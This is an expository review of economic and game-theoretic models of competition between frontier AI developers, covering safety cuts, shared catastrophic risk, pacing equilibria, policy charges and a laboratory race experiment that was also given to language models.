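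The model also leaves out time. The prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, and a slower race doesn't give researchers longer to learn how to make AI safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so delay can reduce the danger even if a developer devotes the same share of its resources to safety. Much of the case for pacing rests on this benefit. Because the 2013 model omits it, the model can show why developers skip precautions but not how long they should wait.

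In the model, each unit of safety slows a team down by the same amount. This fits monitoring that uses scarce compute or a test that delays a release. It fits less well when the same work makes a product both safer and more useful, such as making an AI system follow instructions more reliably. A developer has a commercial reason to do that work even in a fierce race, so the model is best read as describing precautions that don't pay for themselves.

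Only the winner's precautions matter in the 2013 model because the losers never build anything. In practice, several frontier developers run powerful models at once, and the company in third place could cause a disaster just as the leader could. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too and found that this made the race more dangerous. Take two ignorant teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and no luck. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each precaution still slows a team as much as before but does only half as much to protect its prize.

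The 2013 model also gives teams no way to stay out of the race. Its payoffs can't fall below zero, so a team never has reason to regret entering. These assumptions exclude a possibility that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their own model, where firms in a large enough market race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value.

The model ignores harm to people outside the race. Suppose two ignorant teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 face a 50% risk of disaster, and a disaster would harm the public by ten times the prize's value to the winner. The teams' combined expected payoff is 0.5, so the race still looks worthwhile to them, but the public's expected loss is 5. Fudenberg and Koh also leave such losses out of their model, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some of them into account.

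## Separating lost rank from shared danger

A developer that cuts its safety testing often harms others in two ways. It overtakes its rivals, which is a positional externality, and it raises the chance of a disaster that hits everyone, which is a shared-hazard externality. A policy that corrects only one of these harms may leave developers racing because of the other.

### Two versions of an invented race

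In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize of 100, and neither gets anything if there is a disaster. If both test fully, there is no risk of disaster and each has a 50% chance of winning. Either can cut its testing, and each cut adds 10 percentage points to the risk.

In the rank version, cutting also helps a developer win. If only one developer cuts, its chance of winning rises to 80% and its rival's falls to 20%. In the savings version, the odds stay at 50% whatever anyone does, but a developer that cuts saves 7 in costs. The expected payoffs are:

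| | Rank version | Savings version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts | 50 each | 50 each |
| One cuts | 72 for the one that cuts, 18 for the other | 52 for the one that cuts, 45 for the other |
| Both cut | 40 each | 47 each |

The 72 is the prize of 100 multiplied by the 80% chance of winning it and the 90% chance that no disaster happens. The 52 is half the prize multiplied by the same 90%, plus the 7 saved.

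Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to cut is much stronger in the rank version. Whatever its rival does, a developer gains 22 by cutting in that version, compared with 2 in the savings version.

In the rank version, the contest leads both developers to cut safety, but only the resulting danger leaves them worse off. A developer that cuts alone improves its odds of winning, which moves 27 from its rival to itself. Once both have cut, the odds are even again, and their combined loss of 20 comes from a 20% risk of losing the prize of 100. If the cuts were harmless, both developers would still make them and would end up where they started.

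### What a charge has to cover

A regulator could charge each developer for the danger its safety cut imposes on its rival. If the rival has an even chance of winning 100, an extra 10 points of risk costs it 5, so the charge is 5. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar charge for firms that automate jobs and so shrink the demand they all depend on. With N firms, each bears 1/N of the loss it causes, and the tax covers the rest. With two developers, the cut destroys 10 in expected prize money, of which the developer that made it bears 5 and the charge covers the other 5.

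A charge of 5 is enough to prevent a cut in the savings version, since a developer that cuts alone now gets 47 instead of 50. In the rank version it still gets 67, so it cuts anyway. Raising the charge to 10, the two developers' combined loss from one cut, doesn't prevent the cut either, because the cutter still gets 62. A charge of 32 is enough, since it leaves the cutter with 40. That charge equals the full fall in the rival's payoff, from 50 to 18, including its lost rank.

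The charge of 10 fails because it counts the cutter's gain twice. It is the developers' combined loss, which is the rival's loss of 32 minus the cutter's gain of 22. The cutter already counts that gain when deciding whether to cut, so the regulator shouldn't also subtract it from the charge. Any charge above 22 would stop this particular cut, but 32 is also right when cutting saves money, because a developer will then cut only if the saving is more than the combined loss of 10. Harm to the public would be added to the charge in both versions.

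How much of the 32 is lost rank depends on the order of counting. If the danger is counted first, the rival loses 5 to the danger and then 27 to worse odds. If the odds are counted first, it loses 30 to worse odds and only 2 to the danger, because a developer with a 20% chance of winning has less to lose in a disaster. Both orders are correct, and the same ambiguity affects attempts to split the causes of a real race.

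Developers competing for rank will also accept much more danger. In the savings version, they stop cutting once each cut adds more than 14 points of risk, because the expected loss from their own prize then exceeds the 7 they save. In the rank version, cutting remains worthwhile until each cut adds 37.5 points. If each cut adds 35 points, a developer that cuts alone expects 52 instead of 50, so both cut, the risk reaches 70%, and each expects just 15. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned of this outcome, in which competing companies could reduce their safety spending until winning was barely worth it, even counting the winner's advantages in reputation, data, staff and customers.

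### When danger restrains nobody

In the invented race, a developer that keeps testing makes a disaster less likely, so the danger gives it some reason to hold back. That reason disappears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the rival will go ahead anyway and the risk is the same whoever goes first.

The shared danger cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose deploying a powerful AI system costs 10, and there is a 60% chance that it works safely and earns the first player 100. Otherwise, there is a disaster and each player loses 200. The player who deploys first expects 60 − 10 − 80, or −30. The one who waits gets no prize but faces the same danger, so it expects −80. Deploying first is better by 50. If each player loses 2,000 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs are −750 and −800, and deploying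 first is still better by 50.

Both players would prefer that neither deployed, which would give each a payoff of zero. But the paper treats the race as already under way, with the rival advancing by default. If a player could get its rival to wait by waiting itself, the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. How much the shared danger restrains developers therefore depends on how they expect their own restraint to affect their rivals.

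Danger can even give a developer a reason to hurry. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 50%. If a disaster means a loss of 200, the expected loss is 100 from waiting and 80 from deploying first, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 50 to 70. If a disaster means a loss of 2,000, the advantage rises to 250. Both developers can believe they are the more careful one, although at most one of them can be right. The paper calls the extra motive to deploy first a "saviour premium" and attributes the reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk.

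The paper offers a separate remedy for each force. Liability makes the developer that deploys pay for the danger, while sharing the prize makes leading less valuable. In the rank version of the invented race, neither developer would gain from cutting if the winner had to give the loser a little over 40% of the prize. In the savings version, sharing the prize wouldn't discourage cutting, because the cut doesn't affect who wins.

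### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan estimated how much each force might contribute to a race between AI developers. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5%, and the developer chooses one share for capability research for the whole period.

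In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. But slowing down also keeps a dangerous system in use for longer. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, waiting would only add to the danger, and neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down.

A disaster at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no disaster, each developer keeps its ordinary business, worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize, but even the last to finish has a chance.

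Gan's hurdle is the smallest reduction in danger for which a developer would accept another month of delay. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of disaster over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 gives an 11% chance of disaster, and 1.39 gives a 75% chance. With a hurdle of 1% a month, a developer will wait another month if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.01.

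If a common rule binds everyone, the hurdle is r, the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth when it arrives a month later. The hurdle for a racing developer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of everything they have at stake, or Π/(Π + NB). The sensitivity of the contest is κ. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.

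Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a π of 0.5 and a κ of 0.075. With that κ, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

For example, suppose three developers each have an ordinary business worth $100 billion and are competing for a prize worth $300 billion. When they are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize, so each has $200 billion at stake. If one developer waits a month while the others continue, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. This costs it about $5 billion, or 2.5% of its stake, and discounting costs another 0.25%.

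In return, a disaster becomes less likely. But only one of the three developers has slowed down, so the hazard falls by a third as much as it would if they all had. For that developer's delay to make up for a loss of 2.75%, a month's delay by all three would have to lower the cumulative hazard by three times that, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody's odds change, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough, which is 33 times smaller than the reduction needed when one developer slows down alone.

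A company that owned all three developers would choose the pace of the common rule, since it would gain nothing from one of them winning the prize instead of another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also compares competing firms with a monopolist. When the firms can see each other's progress, they advance at least as far into danger before stopping as the monopolist would.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

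Gan splits the racing hurdle of 8.3% into 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the shared hazard and 7.5% for the contest. The 7.5% depends on both the contest and the shared hazard, so the 15-to-1 ratio between the last two terms doesn't measure their relative importance. In the dollar example, worse odds cost the developer 2.5% of its stake. The contest term is three times that because a developer acting alone gets only a third of the reduction in hazard that a common rule would bring.

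The table shows what happens in the model when developers respond to both forces, to one of them, or to neither.

| Forces at work | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared-hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared-hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

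Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the shared-hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The contest accounts for less of the gap when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% risk of catastrophe in a full-speed race. The contest then accounted for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, for an average of 44%. In this case, removing the shared-hazard externality slows developers more than removing the contest does.

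In both scenarios, each force worsens the other, so a policy that weakened either would reduce the risk. According to Gan, publishing all capability findings immediately would remove both forces, while restraint by one developer or audits of safety work would leave most of the race intact.

More developers mean more racing in this model, as in most cases of the 2013 one. Going from two developers to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% a month. Developers then put all the compute they can into research, which raises the risk from 53% to 81%. Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, so these increases come from stronger incentives to race, not from the extra systems.

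The 6% risk under the common rule requires a drastic slowdown, in which developers would spend almost nothing on capability research and the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, it could lower the risk only to 47%.

### Can these percentages be trusted?

Gan's November 2026 working paper is unreviewed, and Gan did not measure the strength of the contest. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chose the κ that would make them do so. At that speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the shared hazard can explain why developers would refuse a month's delay that lowered the hazard by up to 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The contest would therefore include anything else that makes real developers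 hurry, such as rivalry between governments or a belief that the danger is small.

The results depend heavily on κ. If the contest were half as sensitive to a lead, developers would use 8% of their compute for research and the risk would be 49%, while if it were twice as sensitive, they would race at the maximum speed. Data on how many customers a developer gains for each month of lead would help determine κ, but the calibration doesn't use any.

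The split depends more on the assumed danger of the race than on its assumed speed. If racing developers used 25% or 75% of their compute for research, removing the contest first would still close 90% to 92% of the gap. But if a full-speed race had a 15% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest first would close only 35% of it. If that risk were below about 11.8%, discounting and the shared-hazard externality would be enough in the model to push developers to use more than 50% of their compute for research, even without a contest.

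Estimates of the danger are very uncertain. The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the number of developers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and called itself "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The 25% is Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These surveys make the 91% figure hard to rely on, but they don't show that the contest is irrelevant, because risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff than in an average future.

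If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce a stable race at 50%, because each month would be so dangerous that hurrying through the period would avoid a good deal of the danger.

Gan's common rule is the best uniform pace for the developers, which may differ from the best pace for society. The model leaves out the benefits of better models to consumers, which would favour a faster pace. Customers would wait longer for those models under the rule, although the compute freed from research would let developers serve more customers with existing models. The model also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people with no stake in the developers. Counting that harm would favour a slower pace, probably much slower if the catastrophe could kill large numbers of people.

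Developers in the model can't change speed partway through, though most of the danger comes late. Gan places three quarters of the hazard of a full-speed race in its last three months. The AI Futures Project pointed out that a fixed limit on research compute gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable and time is less valuable. A rule that tightened as AI became more capable could probably add more safety for each month of delay. Developers with fixed speeds also can't respond to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh allow them to.

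An experiment could separate the two forces more directly by changing how much a lead is worth while keeping the danger the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* instead used three treatments that varied the risk that unsafe players themselves faced, while the presence of a rival and the incentive to get ahead stayed constant. It therefore can't show how much less people would race if there were less to gain from winning.

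### The two externalities compared

| | Positional externality | Shared-hazard externality |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Rivals, who lose the rank that the developer gains | Everyone, including the developer itself and the public |
| What one developer's restraint does | The developer falls behind and its rivals gain | Everyone becomes somewhat safer, including rivals who gave up nothing |
| What an equal cut in testing by all does | The ranking stays the same, so nobody gets ahead | The danger rises for everyone |

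## When developers race and when they hold back

In the 2013 model and in Gan's, each developer chooses its course once and can't respond to its rivals. Real developers watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms do the same and asked when they would slow down without government help. In their model, racing is inevitable only if the danger is small or the firms have already gone far beyond what is safe.

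### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The level of capability that the world can handle safely rises at a fixed rate g, which is less than 1. This safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions' preparations. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until it rises to meet them.

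A firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β, which measures the positional externality. Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. A firm that races for one unit of time while its rival stands still multiplies its own profit by 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%. If both race for that long, each multiplies its profit by only 2.7.

Firms that are level at the threshold can also pace, staying safe by advancing with the threshold at speed g. If one firm is ahead, it must let the other catch up before they can pace. The follower races until it draws level, and the leader decides when to slow down and wait. All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress.

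### Three levels of danger

The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur when a firm is above the threshold. In the simplest case, the hazard does not depend on how far above the threshold the firm is. The table gives the general cutoffs and their values for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Hazard | In the example | Chance of disaster in one unit of time | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
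|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Below 39% | Race only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 39% to 63% | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Above 63% | Pace only |

The first cutoff is the hazard below which both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. Profits grow at α − β when both race and at g(α − β) when both pace, so the cutoff is the growth that racing adds, (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. Below it, no threat can hold a firm back, because racing guarantees the firm at least the profits of a joint race. Its rival can't go faster than it does, and a slower rival only increases its profit.

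The second cutoff applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race regardless. For each moment that the leader paces, it avoids the hazard but gives up 1 − g of progress, which reduces its growth by (1 − g)α. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even as its rival closes in, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

The chances of disaster in the table are high because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and those profits grow very fast. Faster safety research would lower both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, pacing would slow growth less, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. They would fall by the same amount if α and β were both a fifth as large.

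When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. More patient firms then find it easier to pace, because they give more weight to the worst dangers, which come late in the race. But danger may itself reduce patience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

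Even when the hazard is high, whether firms hold back depends on where they start. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 per unit of time (the rate in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples), two equally advanced firms above the threshold would pause to let safety catch up only if that took less than about an eighth of a unit of time. With a hazard of 1.5, they would wait up to about a quarter of a unit. If the wait were longer, they would keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and would be in danger throughout the pause. Nobody knows whether today's models are above such a threshold, or how far above it they might be.

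### What rivalry does to the cutoffs

A larger β lowers the first cutoff. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 while α stays at 2, the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. More of each firm's progress cancels out the other's, so a joint race brings less growth to offset the danger. If β were almost as large as α, the firms would gain almost nothing from racing together and could sustain pacing at nearly any hazard. The result is less clear when the hazard rises with distance, because β then affects the effective hazard too.

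The second cutoff stays at 1.0 because a leader facing a rival that never slows loses β to that rival's progress whatever it does. The firms can therefore still get stuck in a race at every hazard where they could before. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the positional externality creates the middle region. Without it, the firms would race at any hazard below a single cutoff and pace at any hazard above it.

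This result is compatible with Gan's finding that a stronger contest for the prize makes developers race harder, because the two results come from changing different things. Raising β alone makes a rival's progress more harmful without making a firm's own progress more profitable. But when a leader takes customers from its rival, its gain and the rival's loss rise together. If α rises to 3 and β to 2, the first cutoff stays at 0.5 and the second rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Racing is then possible at higher levels of danger, which is consistent with Gan's model.

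### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think the AI race can't be stopped often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does best to race whatever the other does. Others describe it as a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each can catch a rabbit alone, but one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best to go after the stag only if he trusts the other to join in.

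The middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model can resemble either game, depending on whether the firms can respond to each other. Suppose first that they can't, and that each firm starts at the threshold and commits permanently to racing or pacing. The hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. The table gives the value of a firm's future profits as a multiple of its initial profit per unit of time.

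| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing whether the other races or holds back, but when both race, each gets 0.345 instead of the 0.400 it would get if both held back.

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh where developers can respond to each other, the effective hazard is again 0.9, and a leader at the threshold is 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races. If it slows down and lets the rival draw level, but the rival keeps racing, the leader can resume racing and end up with 0.340. If the rival paces with it instead, the leader gets 0.370. The leader therefore faces a stag hunt, and a fairly safe one, because it loses only a slim lead if the rival keeps racing. It should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17%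 chance that the rival will join in.

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a developer has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the others more, gains more from joint restraint, loses less by being the only one to hold back, gains less by racing while the others hold back, or suffers more when everyone races. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is never enough to make cooperation the better choice. But the paper points out that a prisoner's dilemma played repeatedly can come to resemble a stag hunt, because players who break away can expect retaliation in later rounds.

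Retaliation can also support pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other stops. The threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium there, so carrying it out is in a firm's own interest. But cooperation of this kind need not be safe. If the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

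*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the race can be a stag hunt even without retaliation if disaster is bad enough. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligent AI, and only the first system to arrive matters. If neither builds, both get zero. A side that builds while the other holds back gains W if its system is safe and loses D if it isn't, so it does better to hold back too if the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if D equals W and 10% if D is nine times W. It doesn't depend on how much a side would hate to lose the race, because a side that breaks a joint pause has no rival building against it.

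The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Whether such beliefs would restrain them depends on what they value. Someone who regards extinction as nine times as bad as winning is good would keep to a joint pause if the chance of extinction were 10%. A firm that cares only about its profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, would keep to the pause only if the risk were much higher. A commenter on the post pointed out that personal motives can also favour speed, since a leader might hope that superintelligent AI would save him from dying of old age.

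*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. It argues that advocates of racing exaggerate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point is an objection to comparing a developer's payoffs as though its rival's choice were already fixed. This objection is strong when the rival can see what the developer is doing, but much weaker when the rival can't see or has already committed to a choice.

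Which remedies work depends on which game developers are in. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* observes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true. For instance, reassuring developers that their rivals will hold back could be enough only in a stag hunt. A government that can't tell which game developers are in therefore takes less risk by preparing to enforce restraint.

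### More firms in the race

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and other models give conflicting results for larger numbers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms share a fixed pool of resources and put more of it into speed as their number grows. They expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence when the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they race even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

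Firms can have reason to keep racing even when all of them would be better off if nobody built the system. Suppose, for illustration, that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster costs every firm 100, and losing to a safe rival is worth zero. If two firms race carefully enough to keep the risk of disaster at 30%, the winner's expected payoff is 70 − 30, or 40. If six firms race and the risk is 60%, it is 40 − 60, or −20. But a firm that drops out still faces the disaster. If the other five carry on at the same risk, its expected payoff is −60, compared with about −53 if it stays in and has a one-in-six chance of winning.

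Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, gave the same reason in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). She said firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The article suggests that this explains why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules for the whole industry. That combination is rational in the model, but a firm that wanted rules only to hinder its competitors could behave the same way.

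Gan reaches a different result by changing how an extra firm affects the total hazard. In the main version of the model, a newcomer leaves the industry's total hazard at a given research share unchanged, so every other firm contributes a smaller part of it. Each firm's speed then adds less to the hazard, which gives the firm less reason to slow down. In a second version, the other firms' systems remain as dangerous as before, and the newcomer adds its own hazard.

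In that second version, adding firms doesn't necessarily make them go faster. With a prize worth three times a firm's ordinary business, the hurdle for another month of delay is 7.5% with two firms, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. More rivals give a firm more business to steal, but they also reduce its chance of winning the prize, so ordinary business, which doesn't depend on speed, makes up more of its stake. In the earlier example with a $300 billion prize, falling a month behind cost one of three firms $5 billion of a $200 billion stake. With five firms, it would cost $3.6 billion of a $160 billion stake.

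In the cases Gan calculated, with one to five firms, more firms still mean more danger because there are more dangerous systems. A merger would therefore make the industry safer in both versions of Gan's model, though in the second it might not slow the remaining firms.

The number of firms also affects how rivals respond when one firm slows down. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down as well. A cautious government-backed project could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, when one firm slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times a firm's ordinary business, where N is the number of firms. This is always true with two firms, but with four the prize must be more than eight times the ordinary business, and if it is smaller, the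 rivals speed up.

When one firm slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which may lead them to speed up. A firm with a better chance of winning has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason for caution. But when several firms are competing, a better chance also means that the firm gains more from each extra month of lead. The reason for caution is stronger when the prize is large compared with ordinary business.

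### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make developers too slow, at least by their own standards. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. A release reveals whether the system is safe. The firm can withdraw an unsafe system to prevent further harm, but must pay for part of the harm already done. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

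Suppose that the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, with an 80% chance that they are safe. The market for a safe system is worth 100 in each of two periods. An unsafe system costs 450 in the period when it is released, and firms that release together split the earnings and the costs. Private tests take one period and are always right. The expected payoffs depend on how much of the market the first firm keeps:

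| | First firm keeps 60% | First firm keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 40 each | 40 each |
| One releases early | 38 for the early firm, 32 for the other | 46 for the early firm, 24 for the other |
| Both release early | 35 each | 35 each |

With a 70% share, releasing early is best whatever the rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and both release too soon. With a 60% share, they are in a stag hunt. Neither would release early alone, but each would if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A modest advantage from being first can therefore start a race if the firms begin to worry that the other will release early.

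Such races are more likely when developers' systems are similar. An early lead is worth most when the rival also has a safe system to sell, since a firm whose rival fails gets the whole market anyway. Choi and colleagues consider this a realistic concern because so many AI products build on the same few models.

Similarity has the opposite effect when private tests are poor. A firm then learns more about its own system from a rival's release than from its own tests, so each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk. In the model, as the chance that the systems are unsafe rises, premature release gives way to a stage where too few firms release early, and then to one where none do, which is the right outcome at that level of risk.

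"Too few" here means fewer than would maximize the firms' joint profits. If an unsafe system would greatly harm the public, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually best off when neither firm releases early, so the firms' hesitation would be welcome. The model also suits faults that show up quickly and that a firm can fix by withdrawing the product. A firm can't learn from its rival's disaster if the disaster destroys both firms.

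### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement about the effect of adding firms comes from different assumptions about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new firm resources of its own. Real entry is somewhere in between, because new developers bring new investors' money but, while chips are scarce, also bid for hardware that existing developers would have used. A fixed pool is probably the better assumption over a few months, and Gan's is probably better over several years, when manufacturers can expand.

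The models also differ in how much of the danger one developer can remove by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a leader that waits at the threshold removes all of it until its rival overtakes it. Each of Gan's three developers controls only a third of the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a player that waits removes none, because the rival goes ahead anyway. It is therefore most plausible that a single developer will hold back when it has a clear lead, which is also when Anthropic promises to delay. Having many competitors makes this least plausible, because a leader that waits has to trust several followers at once.

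All of Fudenberg and Koh's results assume that the firms agree on how dangerous racing is, but real developers disagree. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.3 and its rival puts it at 0.9, with the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The first firm would rather race together than pace together, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. The second would pace if the first did too, but since the first will race regardless, the second does best to race as well.

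## Evidence that falling behind makes developers cut safety

In many of these models, a developer that expects its rival to race does best to race too. In a laboratory version of the race, players tended to copy a rival's risk-taking, but the evidence that falling behind made them reckless is weak. Developers have written exceptions into their safety policies that depend on what rivals do. But several also stopped valuable work in 2026 after safety problems, without waiting for others to stop.

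### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players couldn't plan for the last round.

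The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned points each round. They got 1 each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had done so, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Players who tied faced this risk too, but losers did not.

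Even in the 90% treatment, players had a strong incentive to choose unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize but faces a 10% chance of a setback. That player's expected total is about 99 points, and the other player gets 8.6.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards, and 58% of them were unsafe. The table compares these choices with those in a computer model where players use simple strategies and copy whoever earns the most.

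| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the computer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

People responded to the risk much less than the computer model's players did. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but the data didn't support it. In the 10% treatment, which they added later, people did choose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

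### Copying a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it next were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. Players also tended to return to safe development after a rival had chosen it. This is roughly how firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep each other in check.

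The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one version of the analysis and 27% in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the second). But among players who had made an unsafe choice themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to make another.

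One reason is that unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who make many of them tend to be in the lead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used the same data and found that winners had chosen unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter would have to put some players behind at random to separate the effect of rank from the habits that produced it. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't do this, and they warn against reading their results as cause and effect. They also found these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that the patterns are due to chance.

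The rules of the game gave players who were behind a reason to take risks, because a player who lost never suffered a setback from unsafe choices. Weak teams in the 2013 model cut safety for a similar reason, but a real developer can cause a disaster without taking the lead.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, who include both of the original experimenters, gave the game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

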